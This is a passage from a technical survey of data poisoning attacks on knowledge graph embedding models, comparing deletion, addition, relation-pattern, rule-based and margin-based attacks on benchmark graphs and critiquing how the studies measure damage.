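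Cosine similarity may do so well on WN18RR because the training data often contain the target with its head and tail swapped, since WordNet relations such as "derivationally related form" hold in both directions. *LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the target is (feverish, derivationally related form, pyrexia) and the best deletion is (pyrexia, derivationally related form, feverish). DistMult gives these two triples the same feature vector, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1 and the attack finds the reversed fact immediately. For DistMult, deleting that fact is equivalent to deleting a copy of the target from the training data. The plain dot product also increases with the length of the feature vectors, so it can rank another fact higher, and it cut MRR only to 0.89.

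Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the damage on WN18RR to sparsity, since a prediction there depends on few facts. Both explanations can be true, but an attack that removes the reversed copy of the target fact is weak evidence about predictions that the model has to infer from other facts.

TransE can represent a relation that holds in both directions only if the relation's vector is zero, and it ranked only 15 test facts first on WN18RR. Bhardwaj and colleagues used all 15 as targets, and none involves a two-way relation. With so few targets, one fact slipping from first to second place lowers MRR by 0.03, so the differences in that row of the table are less reliable than in the others.

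#### How much of the damage is retraining

On FB15k-237, random deletions next to the target lower MRR from 1.00 to between 0.62 and 0.71. Random deletions anywhere in the graph lower it almost as much, to between 0.63 and 0.75. Removing 100 random triples out of 272,115 can hardly matter to most targets, so most of this drop must come from retraining. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the targets because one training run ranked them first, and a new run will rank some of them lower regardless of the edits.

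On FB15k-237, the best deletion attack lowered DistMult's score to 0.56, while deleting random facts from anywhere in the graph lowered it to 0.68. Choosing which facts to delete therefore accounts for about 0.12 of the total drop of 0.44. On WN18RR, the same random deletion lowered the score only to 0.97, so almost all of the attack's drop to 0.25 comes from the choice of facts.

Starting both training runs from the same vectors would not remove the noise. Méroué and colleagues varied the sources of randomness one at a time, including the starting vectors, the order of the triples, the false triples, and dropout (which switches off random parts of a model during training). Each source alone made predictions roughly as unstable as all of them together. The graphics card also introduced randomness.

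#### Additions do much less

Adding one fact per target rarely lowered MRR by much. On WN18RR, the best additions lowered the MRR of DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE to between 0.86 and 0.89, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for random additions. On FB15k-237, the best additions lowered MRR by at most about 0.06 more than random ones. For TransE on WN18RR, a random addition next to the target lowered MRR to 0.76, slightly further than any chosen addition did.

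Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that TransE's predictions of the target triples on WN18RR depend on hierarchies, such as a wheel being part of a car. Deleting a link breaks the hierarchy, but swapping one entity for another leaves a hierarchy that TransE can still use. In their other 2021 paper, they add facts that support a decoy triple through patterns among relations.

### Later re-tests

Later groups have rerun these attacks, and their results agree only in part. Li and colleagues, who use a language model to choose edits, also ran the older attacks against the same four models, targeting only facts that all four ranked first. For DistMult on WN18RR, direct deletion was again hardly better than random deletion (0.86 against 0.88), and the influence function was again strong, lowering the score to 0.30. But for ConvE, the influence function lowered the score only to 0.86, the same as random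 deletion, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues had reported 0.22. The influence function's estimate depends on sampled data and a hand-tuned correction, so it may be unstable for a deeper model, but the two papers don't settle this.

In the same tests, additions again lowered MRR less than deletions on WN18RR. With the influence function, DistMult's MRR fell to 0.88 for additions and 0.30 for deletions. On FB15k-237, the figures were 0.67 and 0.62. Random additions and random deletions both gave 0.66 on that dataset, so the attack's additions were no more effective than random ones.

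Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (*Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, 2025) tested deletions with ComplEx on FB15k-237, using 50 random test facts that the model ranked first. The methods they tested included Kelpie, which can delete several facts for each target.

| Method | Facts deleted per target | MRR | Targets still ranked first | Average places lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
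| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.821 | 72% | 0.58 |
| Kelpie, one fact | 1 | 0.882 | 78% | 0.28 |
| Direct deletion | 1 | 0.890 | 80% | 0.30 |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.973 | 96% | 0.14 |

CRIAGE barely worked here. Its averages imply that 48 of the 50 targets stayed first, one dropped to second and one to seventh. The drop to seventh accounts for six of the seven places lost, which is why Lonardi and colleagues warn that the average number of places lost is sensitive to outliers. MRR has the opposite bias because it gives most weight to changes at the top of the list.

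The table also shows how much the noise from retraining can vary. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the same model and dataset, and only 51% of their targets still ranked first after random deletions, whereas 96% did here after CRIAGE's deletions. The two groups trained ComplEx with different code and settings, so drops in MRR from different papers cannot be compared unless both papers report the effect of retraining alone. The comparison by Lonardi and colleagues has no random deletions, so it is hard to say how much of even the small drops is due to the attacks.

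A single deletion often fails on a dense graph, and Kelpie's results suggest this is because other facts support the same prediction. *Explaining link prediction* (Rossi, 2022) gives the example of (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Deleting (Barack Obama, president of, USA) will probably not change the prediction, because the graph also records that he was part of the 109th US Congress. An attacker has to remove all the supporting facts.

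Kelpie estimates the effect of removing a set of facts by retraining a single vector. It freezes the whole model, adds a copy of Obama as a new entity, and trains only the copy's vector on his facts. It then trains another copy without the candidate facts and compares the rank of the right answer for the two copies. Because both copies are retrained, the comparison controls for some of the randomness of retraining. Kelpie looks for the smallest set of up to four facts whose removal is estimated to push the right answer far enough down the ranking.

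In the test by Lonardi and colleagues, Kelpie deleted almost four facts per target, and the targets fell about twice as many places in the ranking as when it deleted one. With the extra deletions, 28% of the targets lost first place, compared with 22% after a single deletion. The other 36 of the 50 predictions stayed first even without the facts that Kelpie had identified as their main support.

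## Relation vectors and relation queries

The attacks on facts described so far try to move entity vectors, not relation vectors. The reason given in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* is that a relation appears in so many facts that a few edits can hardly change its vector. That is roughly true of common relations, but many relations in real graphs are rare.

### Are relations too stable to attack?

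The paper argues that an average relation takes part in far more facts than an average entity, and that a vector trained on many facts barely changes when an attacker edits a few of them. For the first claim, it cites Freebase, which has over 30 million entities and only 1,345 relation types. It doesn't test whether relation vectors are harder to change than entity vectors, since all its attacks go through entities.

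The figure of 1,345 appears to belong to FB15k, the sample used in the paper's experiments. Bordes and colleagues, who made FB15k, list 1,345 relations for it and 23,382 for a larger sample with a million entities. *Which Knowledge Graph Is Best for Me?* (2018) counts 70,902 relations in Freebase as a whole. The correction alone doesn't refute the argument, because 3.1 billion triples over 70,902 relations still average about 44,000 each. But the triples are spread very unevenly, with about 70% of the relations occurring in none and only 5% occurring in more than 500.

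Training facts are also unevenly distributed across relations in FB15k. *Analysis of the Impact of Negative Sampling on Link Prediction* (Kotnis and Nastase, 2017) reports that 39% of its relations have at most 10 training facts, while the most frequent has almost 16,000. Only 12% of its entities have 10 or fewer. Rare relations therefore make up a larger share of relations than rare entities do of entities, which contradicts the argument's premise.

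That 39% is about 525 relations, which together have at most 5,250 of the 483,142 training facts, or 1.1%. Perhaps one of the 100 random FB15k facts that the paper attacked involved such a relation. The claim is therefore about right for the paper's targets but wrong for a large minority of relations.

Rare relations matter more than their share of triples suggests. *One-Shot Relational Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2018) points out that completion should be most useful for relations with few triples. About 10% of relations in Wikidata have no more than 10 triples, according to *A Survey On Few-shot Knowledge Graph Completion with Structural and Commonsense Knowledge* (2023). The standard benchmarks are poorly suited to studying rare relations, since relations average about 1,150 training triples in FB15k-237 and 7,900 in WN18RR.

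No experiment seems to have edited facts to move a rare relation's vector, but Kotnis and Nastase offer indirect evidence that this would be easy. They trained four models using several methods of making false triples and grouped the results by how common each relation was. Results for relations with more than 100 training facts closely matched the overall ones, but for rarer relations, MRR depended heavily on the method. If the choice of method matters so much for rare relations, a few edited facts probably would too.

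The 2019 attack would need little change to target a relation. For DistMult, the gradient of the target's score with respect to r is h ⊙ t, so the benefit of deleting another fact (u, r, v) with the same relation is

ε (h ⊙ t) · (u ⊙ v)

The attacker would delete the facts whose entity pairs most resemble the target's. These facts need not contain the target's head or tail, so the edits would pass the same checks as those of an indirect attack. But shifting a relation can change the answers to several queries at once, which suits an attacker who wants broad damage but could expose one who wants a single false answer.

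### How relation vectors encode patterns

A relation vector can be useful to an attacker even if it never moves, because the model applies it to every pair of entities. In *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, Bhardwaj and colleagues build attacks on three patterns that relation vectors can capture:

- Symmetry: (x, r, y) implies (y, r, x), as with "married to".
- Inversion: (x, r′, y) implies (y, r, x), as with "is owned by" and "owns".
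- Composition: (x, r₁, z) and (z, r₂, y) imply (x, r, y). For example, "born in" followed by "city in" gives a person's country of birth.

In an additive model such as TransE, a true triple has x + r ≈ y. If r′ is the inverse of r, then y + r′ ≈ x as well, and combining the two gives

r + r′ ≈ 0

In the toy example, the vector for "born in" was (0.8, −0.3), so the vector for its inverse, "birthplace of", should be near (−0.8, 0.3). If following r₁ and then r₂ is equivalent to following r, then r₁ + r₂ ≈ r. A symmetric relation is its own inverse, so r ≈ −r, and TransE therefore needs a vector near zero for it.

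If the relation vector is zero, the landing point for (h, r, ?) is h itself, so h is the closest candidate and the right answer can rank second at best. *Is Architectural Complexity Overrated?* (Chakraborty, Dahal and colleagues, 2025) lists a result in which TransE ranks the right answer first for 1.3% of WN18RR queries but in the top three for 40.1%. The gap is probably due to the many two-way relations in WN18RR.

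For multiplicative models, Bhardwaj and colleagues start from x ⊙ r ≈ y. The same steps then give

r ⊙ r′ ≈ (1, 1, …, 1)

and r₁ ⊙ r₂ ≈ r for composition. For example, the inverse of (2, 0.5) is (0.5, 2).

The multiplicative rule is less exact, because a multiplicative model only has to score the true triple high, and x ⊙ r doesn't have to equal y. DistMult gives a triple the same score in both directions, so "owns" and "is owned by" can share one vector, and their product need not be one. In ComplEx, the exact inverse of r is its conjugate r̄, since Re(x r ȳ) = Re(y r̄ x̄). Their product is one only in coordinates where r has length 1, such as when r is i and r̄ is −i.

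### An attack that works through the patterns

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate their attack with a bank's graph of people and accounts. A trained model predicts the triple (Karl, affiliated with, Joe the mobster). The attacker adds triples that connect Karl to Bob, whom nobody suspects, through a composition of relations. One triple might link Karl to an account, and another might link that account to Bob. The model then predicts that Karl is affiliated with Bob, and the triple about Joe drops in the ranking.

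The triple (Karl, affiliated with, Bob) is the decoy. Each target gets two decoys, one with a false tail and one with a false head. Adding the decoy itself would achieve nothing, because filtered ranking would then remove it.

The attacker first picks the relations. For symmetry, the attacker uses the target's own relation. For inversion, the attacker searches the trained vectors for the relation that comes closest to being the inverse of the target relation. For composition, the attacker tries every pair of relations (56,169 in FB15k-237) and keeps the pair whose sum or product is closest to the target relation's vector, r. The printed rule for multiplicative inverses looks wrong because it compares the dot product of the two vectors with 1. If each of the 200 coordinate products were close to 1, as multiplicative inversion requires, the dot product would be close to 200.

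Next comes the decoy entity, which Bhardwaj and colleagues choose in three alternative ways. One picks the entity ranked directly below the right answer, whose score should be easy to raise past it. Another picks the entity whose vector is least similar to that of the right answer. The third gives each candidate a "soft truth" value:

truth = 1 − p(added triple) · (1 − p(decoy))

Here p is the model's score, mapped to the range 0 to 1. The attacker chooses the candidate with the lowest value, where the pattern fails most clearly. If the added triple has p = 0.9 and the decoy has p = 0.1, the value is 0.19. With DistMult and the symmetry pattern, the two triples always have the same p, so the value is 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. The attacker therefore picks the decoy whose p is closest to 0.5.

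Composition also needs an entity in the middle, such as the account between Karl and Bob. The formula is the same, except that the product of the two added triples' p values replaces the single p value. Here the attacker picks the middle entity that gives the formula its highest value, on the grounds that it satisfies the pattern best. But the decoy's p doesn't depend on the middle entity, so this picks the entity that makes the added triples least plausible, because an implication with a false premise counts as true in logic. With the decoy at 0.1, two added triples at 0.9 each give a value of 0.27, and two at 0.1 each give 0.99. The implausible links may change the vectors a lot, but they would also be easier for an editor to spot.

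### Results on four models

The targets were all the test facts that the clean model ranked in the top ten, 1,195 to 1,369 on WN18RR and 3,342 to 5,359 on FB15k-237. The symmetry and inversion attacks added one triple per decoy, and the composition attack added two. Each attack made all its edits together before retraining, so a symmetry attack on WN18RR could enlarge the training set by about 3%. The table gives MRR on the targets for the best of the three ways of choosing decoys. "Direct addition" is the 2019 attack, extended to edit facts about both the head and the tail.

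| | Clean | Direct addition | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WN18RR** | | | | | |
| DistMult | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| TransE | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| **FB15k-237** | | | | | |
| DistMult | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
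| ConvE | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| TransE | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The symmetry attack did best or tied for best in every row. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that their attacks beat the earlier ones in all cases, but when scores are rounded to two decimals, symmetry only ties with direct addition for TransE on WN18RR and for ComplEx on FB15k-237. The choice of decoy also mattered a lot. For TransE on WN18RR, symmetry with soft-truth decoys raised MRR from 0.36 to 0.57.

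On FB15k-237, inversion and composition did about as much damage as random additions next to the target. The random additions lowered ComplEx to 0.54, ConvE to 0.56 and TransE to 0.60. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest an attacker would need more edits per target on such a dense graph. Composition, the pattern in the bank example, was the weakest of the three against most models.

#### Why symmetry worked everywhere

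DistMult gives the added triple (t′, r, h) the same score as the decoy (h, r, t′). The attacker has in effect added the decoy in a form that the filter doesn't detect, so the attack is a weak test of whether errors spread through the graph.

ComplEx and ConvE can score a triple and its reverse differently, but Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that in practice the scores are often similar. A model trained on WN18RR would learn to give similar scores because the dataset has many two-way relations, which is consistent with the much smaller damage on FB15k-237. The researchers' training setup may also have contributed, since it used the same vector for a relation in both head and tail queries.

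In TransE, by contrast, adding (t′, r, h) pulls h towards t′ + r, whereas the decoy scores well when h is near t′ − r. These points are 2r apart, so unless r is close to zero, the edit does little to raise the decoy's score. The edit does lower the target's score by moving h, as Bhardwaj and colleagues also explain. But many false facts about h would move it too, so the result is not good evidence that TransE relies on symmetry.

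#### Why the other patterns did less

Inversion attacks need a pair of inverse relations in the graph, which both benchmarks exclude by design. The leak in FB15k came from test triples that inverted training triples, according to *CoDEx* (2020). Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks on the older WN18, where 14 of the 18 relations form reverse pairs (*Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, 2020). There, inversion lowered ComplEx from 0.99 to 0.84, while symmetry lowered it to 0.89. Inversion lowered DistMult only from 0.82 to 0.79. That may be because DistMult can give both relations of a pair the same vector, and a search for two vectors that multiply to one would miss such a pair.

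The composition attack improved TransE's predictions of the target triples on WN18RR instead of degrading them. Their MRR rose from 0.36 to 0.53, and the share ranked first rose from 3% to 27%. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the decoys rose in the ranking too. They suggest that WN18RR contains no compositions, so adding some helped TransE on all triples. Alternatively, the edits may have pushed the vectors of two-way relations away from zero, so that the head no longer ranked first in its own query. Comparing the lengths of the relation vectors before and after the attack would test this.

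### Ranking relations instead of entities

A relation query such as (Marie Curie, ?, Warsaw) fixes both entities and ranks the relations. In TransE the best relation is the one whose vector lies closest to t − h. The derivation for entity queries carries over, with relations as the candidates:

smallest shift in h or t = gap / (2‖r − r′‖)

DistMult ranks relations by the dot product of their vectors with h ⊙ t. The smallest shift in h that closes the score gap between relations r and r′ has a norm of that gap divided by ‖t ⊙ (r − r′)‖. Because the candidates are relation vectors, shifting one can change the ranking for any pair of entities.

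Relations with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so a small shift can swap their ranks. In the toy example, t − h is (0.8, −0.4) and "born in" is (0.8, −0.3). If "lived in" is (0.7, −0.5), the squared distances from t − h are 0.01 for "born in" and 0.02 for "lived in". The two relation vectors are 0.224 apart, so a shift of 0.022 in t − h can make them tie. Making Paris tie with Warsaw took a shift of 0.071.

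Marie Curie lived in Warsaw, so a model that ranks "lived in" first for Curie and Warsaw is correct, even if the evaluation counts the answer as an error. FB15k also has relations that are redundant in meaning, as *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* notes, so some apparent flips would only swap one relation name for another. To evaluate an attack on relation queries, a person would need to check which changed answers are false.

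Relation queries have far fewer candidates than entity queries, so random ranking scores higher on them. WN18RR has only 11 relations, so a random ranking would put the right one in the top ten 91% of the time and reach an MRR of about 0.27. A model with an MRR of 0.3 on these queries is barely better than random ranking. On FB15k-237, which has 237 relations, random ranking gives an MRR of about 0.03 for relation queries and 0.0007 for entity queries.

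DistMult's scoring is symmetric, so it ranks relations identically for (Marie Curie, ?, Warsaw) and (Warsaw, ?, Marie Curie). If the graph has both "born in" and "birthplace of", the top-ranked relation must be wrong for at least one of the two queries, even without an attack.

Gul and Bhat evaluate tail prediction and relation prediction separately, and find that DualE performs best on tails and Flow-Modulated Scoring on relations. A model that resists attacks on entity queries may therefore be weak on relation queries. Gul and Bhat's robustness test adds 5% to 30% noise to the published metrics, not to the models, to check whether the ranking of models holds.

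For rare relations, models often predict the wrong relation even on clean data. *Knowledge Graph Refinement based on Triplet BERT-Networks* (2022) tested 664 FB15k relations with fewer than 20 facts each. Its model ranked the right relation first for 64% of the test queries, compared with 53% for KG-BERT, an earlier language model.

A literature search found no attack on relation queries and no measurement of how far a vector must shift to change their answers. The nearest match is *CHE-TKG* (2026), which introduces a model for graphs whose facts change over time. It reports relation prediction on clean data and, in a separate test, adds random noise to the trained model's entity vectors. Kapoor and colleagues added noise to relation vectors, but they mixed it with noise in head vectors. Measuring the shift needed to change a relation query's answer would take little compute for TransE and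 DistMult. On FB15k-237, it would require comparing each of 20,466 test triples with 236 wrong relations, or about 4.8 million comparisons.

### Swapped and reversed relations

Researchers have more often altered the relations in the training facts and then measured ordinary link prediction. Chakraborty and colleagues did this to compare their own model, RelatE, with TransE and RotatE. RelatE gives each entity and relation a list of angles and a list of sizes. A relation adds its angles to the head's and rescales the head's sizes, and the score drops as the result gets further from the tail. Inverse relations have opposite angles, and composing relations adds their angles.

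They altered the training facts in five ways. Three were adding random triples, deleting true triples, and adding false triples that looked plausible by type. The other two involved relations. A relation swap keeps both entities and picks a new relation at random, so (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) might become (Marie Curie, married to, Warsaw). A direction flip turns the original fact into (Warsaw, born in, Marie Curie).

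Averaged over the five tests, Hits@10 fell by 19.1% for RelatE, 24.0% for RotatE and 32.8% for TransE. Relation swaps hurt TransE most, cutting its MRR by 75%. Across swaps, random additions and plausible false triples, MRR fell by 55% to 75% for TransE, 37% to 51% for RotatE and 21% to 44% for RelatE. The tests probably used FB15k-237. Deletion lowered RelatE's MRR by 0.071, reported as 21%, which implies a starting MRR of 0.34, its score on that graph.

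These results measure resistance to noise, because the program chose the edits at random. The paper does not state what share of the facts each test changed, so the losses can't be compared with those from other studies. The five tests are also hard to compare with one another. A swap deletes a true fact and adds a false one, so it should do more damage than either change by itself. Random additions alone reduced TransE's MRR by 61%, so the extra loss under swaps may come from the missing facts rather than from a special weakness in how TransE handles relations.

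The evidence on direction flips is more limited. Chakraborty and colleagues discuss them mainly using two-dimensional maps of the entity vectors, in which RelatE's clusters stay tighter after the relations "birthPlace" and "wasBornIn" are exchanged. Judging by their names, both relations run from a person to a place, so exchanging them may not reverse anything. These maps also can't show whether the correct answer kept its rank.

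A model can pass either test because it ignores the information the test changes. DistMult, for example, would look almost perfectly robust to direction flips because it ignores direction. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, found something similar in models that use a knowledge graph to answer common-sense questions or recommend products. They trained each model on the original graph, froze it, and then altered every triple. One method swapped the relations of random pairs of triples, and another replaced each relation with the least plausible one available. Accuracy often hardly changed, which suggests that the models made little use of what the relations meant. A small drop in accuracy after a relation swap is therefore evidence of robustness only if the model needs the relations to answer correctly.

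Random swaps also produce mostly absurd facts, which a type check would catch. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026), which tests how well systems retrieve chains of facts from flawed graphs, replaces relations with their opposites, such as "born" with "died" and "parent" with "child". Such a flip would change (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) to (Marie Curie, died in, Warsaw), which is believable but false, since she died in France. Running the same flips on an embedding model would show whether it separates "born in" and "died in" enough to answer both queries correctly.

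## Attacks on overall accuracy and ways to resist them

The attacks on facts described so far start with one fact that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has no such target and usually doesn't know which queries people will ask, so they need another way to tell which training facts matter. Researchers have tried using logical rules learned from the graph for this and, more recently, the scores that a trained model gives its own training facts.

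### Using rules to find the evidence

*Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2022) uses rules such as "if X was born in Z, and Z is a city in Y, then X is a citizen of Y" to choose single edits against chosen targets. A rule's confidence is the share of its predictions that the graph contains as facts. The attack first learns rules from the training graph for 100 seconds. For each target, it then finds the most confident rule that predicts the target from known facts, and deletes one of the facts the rule used. For example, the target (Sawashiro, nationality, Japan), about a Japanese voice actor, follows with a confidence of 0.76 from her birth in Tokyo and Tokyo's location in Japan, so the attack deletes one of these two facts. To add a fact instead, it takes the fact it would have deleted and replaces the entity that is not in the target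 with a random one.

This attacker never saw the model but lowered its accuracy about as much as attackers with full access did. On WN18RR, one deletion per target cut the MRR on 100 targets from 1.00 to 0.28 for ComplEx, 0.24 for DistMult and 0.18 for ConvE, each within 0.01 of the best attack. One addition per target cut it to about 0.88, further than any other addition attack did. It was also confirmed that many WN18RR targets follow from their own reversed copies, by a rule with a confidence of 0.92.

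Betz and colleagues also found a flaw in how Bhardwaj and colleagues had measured damage. Filtered ranking hides known true answers. After the attack, Bhardwaj and colleagues removed the deleted facts and all non-target test facts from the list of known answers, so answers that the filter had hidden could reappear above the target. In one example, this change alone cut MRR from 1.00 to 0.76 without any retraining, and the full attack cut it to 0.62. The filter change therefore caused part of the large drops after random deletions on FB15k-237, which had looked like an effect of retraining.

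With the filter unchanged and results averaged over five runs, retraining DistMult on unedited FB15k-237 data lowered MRR on the targets to 0.87, and the best deletion attack lowered it to 0.82. On WN18RR, MRR was 0.99 after retraining and 0.24 after the best attack. FB15k-237, the denser graph, holds other evidence for the same prediction, as in Rossi's Obama example. For example, it also records that Sawashiro is a Japanese voice actor and lives in Tokyo.

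### Breaking the rules of a whole graph

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, used learned rules to attack a whole graph. Their attacker knows neither the test facts nor the model. It learns the rules with NCRL, a neural network that samples paths through the graph and predicts which relation each path implies. NCRL derives a rule's confidence from the network's attention scores instead of counting correct predictions.

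The deletion attack takes the 50 most confident rules for each relation and gives each training fact a score:

influence of a fact = average or maximum confidence of the rules that predict it

The attack then deletes the facts with the highest influence. These facts are the conclusions of rules, whereas Betz and colleagues delete premises. Deleting (Marie Curie, citizen of, Poland) leaves her birthplace in the graph but removes one example from which a model could learn that birthplace predicts citizenship. If a rule makes 100 predictions and the graph contains 80 of them, deleting 40 of those 80 lowers the rule's standard confidence from 0.8 to 0.4.

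The addition attack takes the ten rules with the lowest confidence for each relation and makes each rule worse by replacing one relation in its premises. It then applies the altered rules to the graph and adds a sample of the false facts they predict. For example, the false fact (James Cameron, born in, USA) supports the false rule "if X studied in Z, and Z is located in Y, then X was born in Y".

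Replacing a relation at random often produces a rule that never applies, because no entity can fill both places in it. Zhao and colleagues therefore choose the relation that most often occurs with the same entities as the original. On WN18RR, additions based on random replacements left DistMult's MRR at 0.40, about the same as on clean data, while additions based on the chosen replacements cut it to 0.24.

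They tested seven models. TransE, DistMult and ComplEx score each fact from its three vectors. RGCN and CompGCN are graph neural networks, and RNNLogic and NCRL learn rules and use them to predict missing facts. The table gives Hits@10, in percent, after edits to 10% of the training facts (about 27,200 facts in FB15k-237 and 8,700 in WN18RR).

| | Clean | Random deletions | Rule-based deletions | Random additions | Rule-based additions |
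|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FB15k-237** | | | | | |
| TransE | 48.2 | 45.4 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 42.3 |
| DistMult | 40.4 | 38.5 | 37.5 | 40.9 | 38.3 |
| ComplEx | 43.0 | 41.0 | 40.2 | 43.7 | 41.3 |
| RGCN | 42.7 | 40.4 | 39.7 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| CompGCN | 53.3 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| RNNLogic | 48.5 | 45.3 | 38.1 | 47.9 | 47.5 |
| NCRL | 54.1 | 54.0 | 48.4 | 49.9 | 49.2 |
| **WN18RR** | | | | | |
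| TransE | 49.9 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 47.1 | 43.2 |
| DistMult | 52.9 | 48.3 | 44.9 | 51.6 | 47.7 |
| ComplEx | 55.8 | 51.2 | 47.4 | 54.5 | 52.4 |
| RGCN | 42.5 | 38.9 | 35.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| CompGCN | 53.8 | 48.4 | 44.3 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| RNNLogic | 52.5 | 46.6 | 36.3 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
| NCRL | 60.9 | 63.1 | 61.1 | 53.0 | 43.7 |

For TransE, DistMult and ComplEx, random deletions caused 55% to 80% of the loss in Hits@10 that rule-based deletions caused, so most of the damage came from losing a tenth of the facts, whichever ones they were. On FB15k-237, rule-based deletions lowered the MRR of both graph neural networks less than random deletions did.

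Choosing deletions by rules made a much bigger difference against RNNLogic, which lost almost a third of its Hits@10 on WN18RR. NCRL lost nothing from deletions on that dataset and gained two points when they were random. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the gain could be noise. They also average robustness across models of each type, which hides the contrast between RNNLogic and NCRL. In the table, rule learners keep an average of 85% of their clean Hits@10 after rule-based deletions on WN18RR, the same as TransE, DistMult and ComplEx, but RNNLogic keeps 69% and NCRL keeps all of it.

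Zhao and colleagues also adapted two targeted attacks from Bhardwaj and colleagues, using random training facts as targets. On WN18RR, these attacks did less damage than random deletions to every model except NCRL, probably because the most damaging deletion for a training fact is often its reversed copy, which helps little in predicting test facts.

### Why additions usually do less harm

Rule-based deletions lowered Hits@10 more than rule-based additions did in 12 of the 14 cases. Deleting a fact removes evidence that nothing replaces, whereas after an addition every true fact still influences the vectors. Deletions harm graph neural networks in a second way, because these models also compute an entity's vector from its neighbours. RGCN's accuracy dropped sharply as Zhao and colleagues raised the share of deleted facts towards 25%, but additions barely affected it.

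They name TransE as the exception. On FB15k-237, even random additions lowered its Hits@10 by four points, while the scores of DistMult and ComplEx rose slightly. TransE predicts a single point for (Marie Curie, born in, ?), so a false birthplace pulls that point away from Warsaw. DistMult can give both the true and the false city high scores. Zhao and colleagues offer another explanation. In the clean TransE model, relations of the same type, such as those about films, had similar vectors. The similarity survived the deletions but mostly disappeared after the additions.

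TransE is not the only exception. NCRL on WN18RR lost 17 points to additions and none to deletions, perhaps because the attacker used NCRL itself to find the rules to break. By MRR, additions also did more harm than deletions to DistMult and ComplEx on WN18RR. DistMult's MRR fell from 0.39 to 0.33 after deletions and to 0.24 after additions, although its Hits@10 fell less after additions. An added false fact may lift one or two wrong entities above a right answer that had ranked first, which cuts its reciprocal rank to a half or a third but leaves it in the top ten. Deleting the evidence for the answer can push it much further down. Whether a model withstands additions better than deletions therefore depends partly on the measure.

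### The separation margin

Rule-based attacks need a graph with regular patterns and a program to learn them. In *Mind The Margins*, Memariani and colleagues instead choose edits by the separation margin described earlier, which is a fact's score minus the 99th percentile of the scores of unrecorded tails. If Warsaw scores 9 for (Marie Curie, born in, ?) and 99% of the unrecorded tails score below 2, the margin is 7. The margin compares a fact's score only with the scores of other tails for the same query, because a score of 9 may be high for one relation and ordinary for another.

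After training a model, they sort all its training facts by margin and delete facts from one of five regions:

- Lowest: the facts with the smallest margins, up to the budget.
- Low-mid: a sample from the 20th to the 40th percentile.
- Mid: a sample from the 40th to the 60th percentile.
- Mid-high: a sample from the 60th to the 80th percentile.
- Highest: the facts with the largest margins, up to the budget.

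For additions, they pick random training facts, keep each fact's head and relation, and add an unrecorded tail from the matching region of that query's candidates. A sixth variant chooses edits at random.

The experiment covered DistMult, ComplEx, Keci, MuRE, RotatE and TransH, a version of TransE that projects entities onto a separate plane for each relation. The seven graphs were the five that Kapoor and colleagues used, plus Nations and CoDEx-S, a general-knowledge graph with 2,034 entities. Testing each model on each graph with five budgets from 2% to 10%, six variants and two kinds of edit took 2,520 runs. Another 2,520 runs used edits chosen from other models' margins, and 42 runs were clean, for a total of 5,082.

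The table gives the change in MRR when 10% of the facts are deleted or added. Each range covers the six models, and each model's figure is the most extreme result among its six variants.

| | Largest loss, deletions | Largest loss, additions | Largest gain, additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nations | 10.0% to 18.2% | 3.7% to 12.1% | 1.0% to 18.2% |
| KINSHIP | 12.8% to 19.6% | 0.1% to 8.1% | 1.7% to 6.0% |
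| UMLS | 18.6% to 24.7% | 2.5% to 7.3% | 0.2% to 4.7% |
| FB15k-237 | 7.1% to 60.9% | 1.7% to 9.4% | 0% to 5.9% |
| CoDEx-S | 15.3% to 19.1% | 0.1% to 7.2% | 0.5% to 11.4% |
| NELL-995-h100 | 6.5% to 13.7% | 3.1% to 12.1% | 0% to 8.3% |
| WN18RR | 14.7% to 37.3% | 1.5% to 14.2% | 0% to 7.5% |

Memariani and colleagues conclude that deleting facts from the three middle regions usually did the most harm. They suggest that the model has barely learned the facts with the lowest margins, and that those with the highest are well supported by other facts, while facts in between shape the vectors but have less support. As in the pattern already described, adding facts with low-scoring tails did the most harm, and adding facts with high-scoring tails often helped.

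#### Does the margin predict the damage?

Reporting only the winning variant makes it hard to tell whether the margin matters. Three of the six variants are middle regions, so by chance they would win half of the 210 cells in each results table, and random selection would win one in six, or 35. Memariani and colleagues say the middle regions win "often" and random edits "rarely", but they give no counts.

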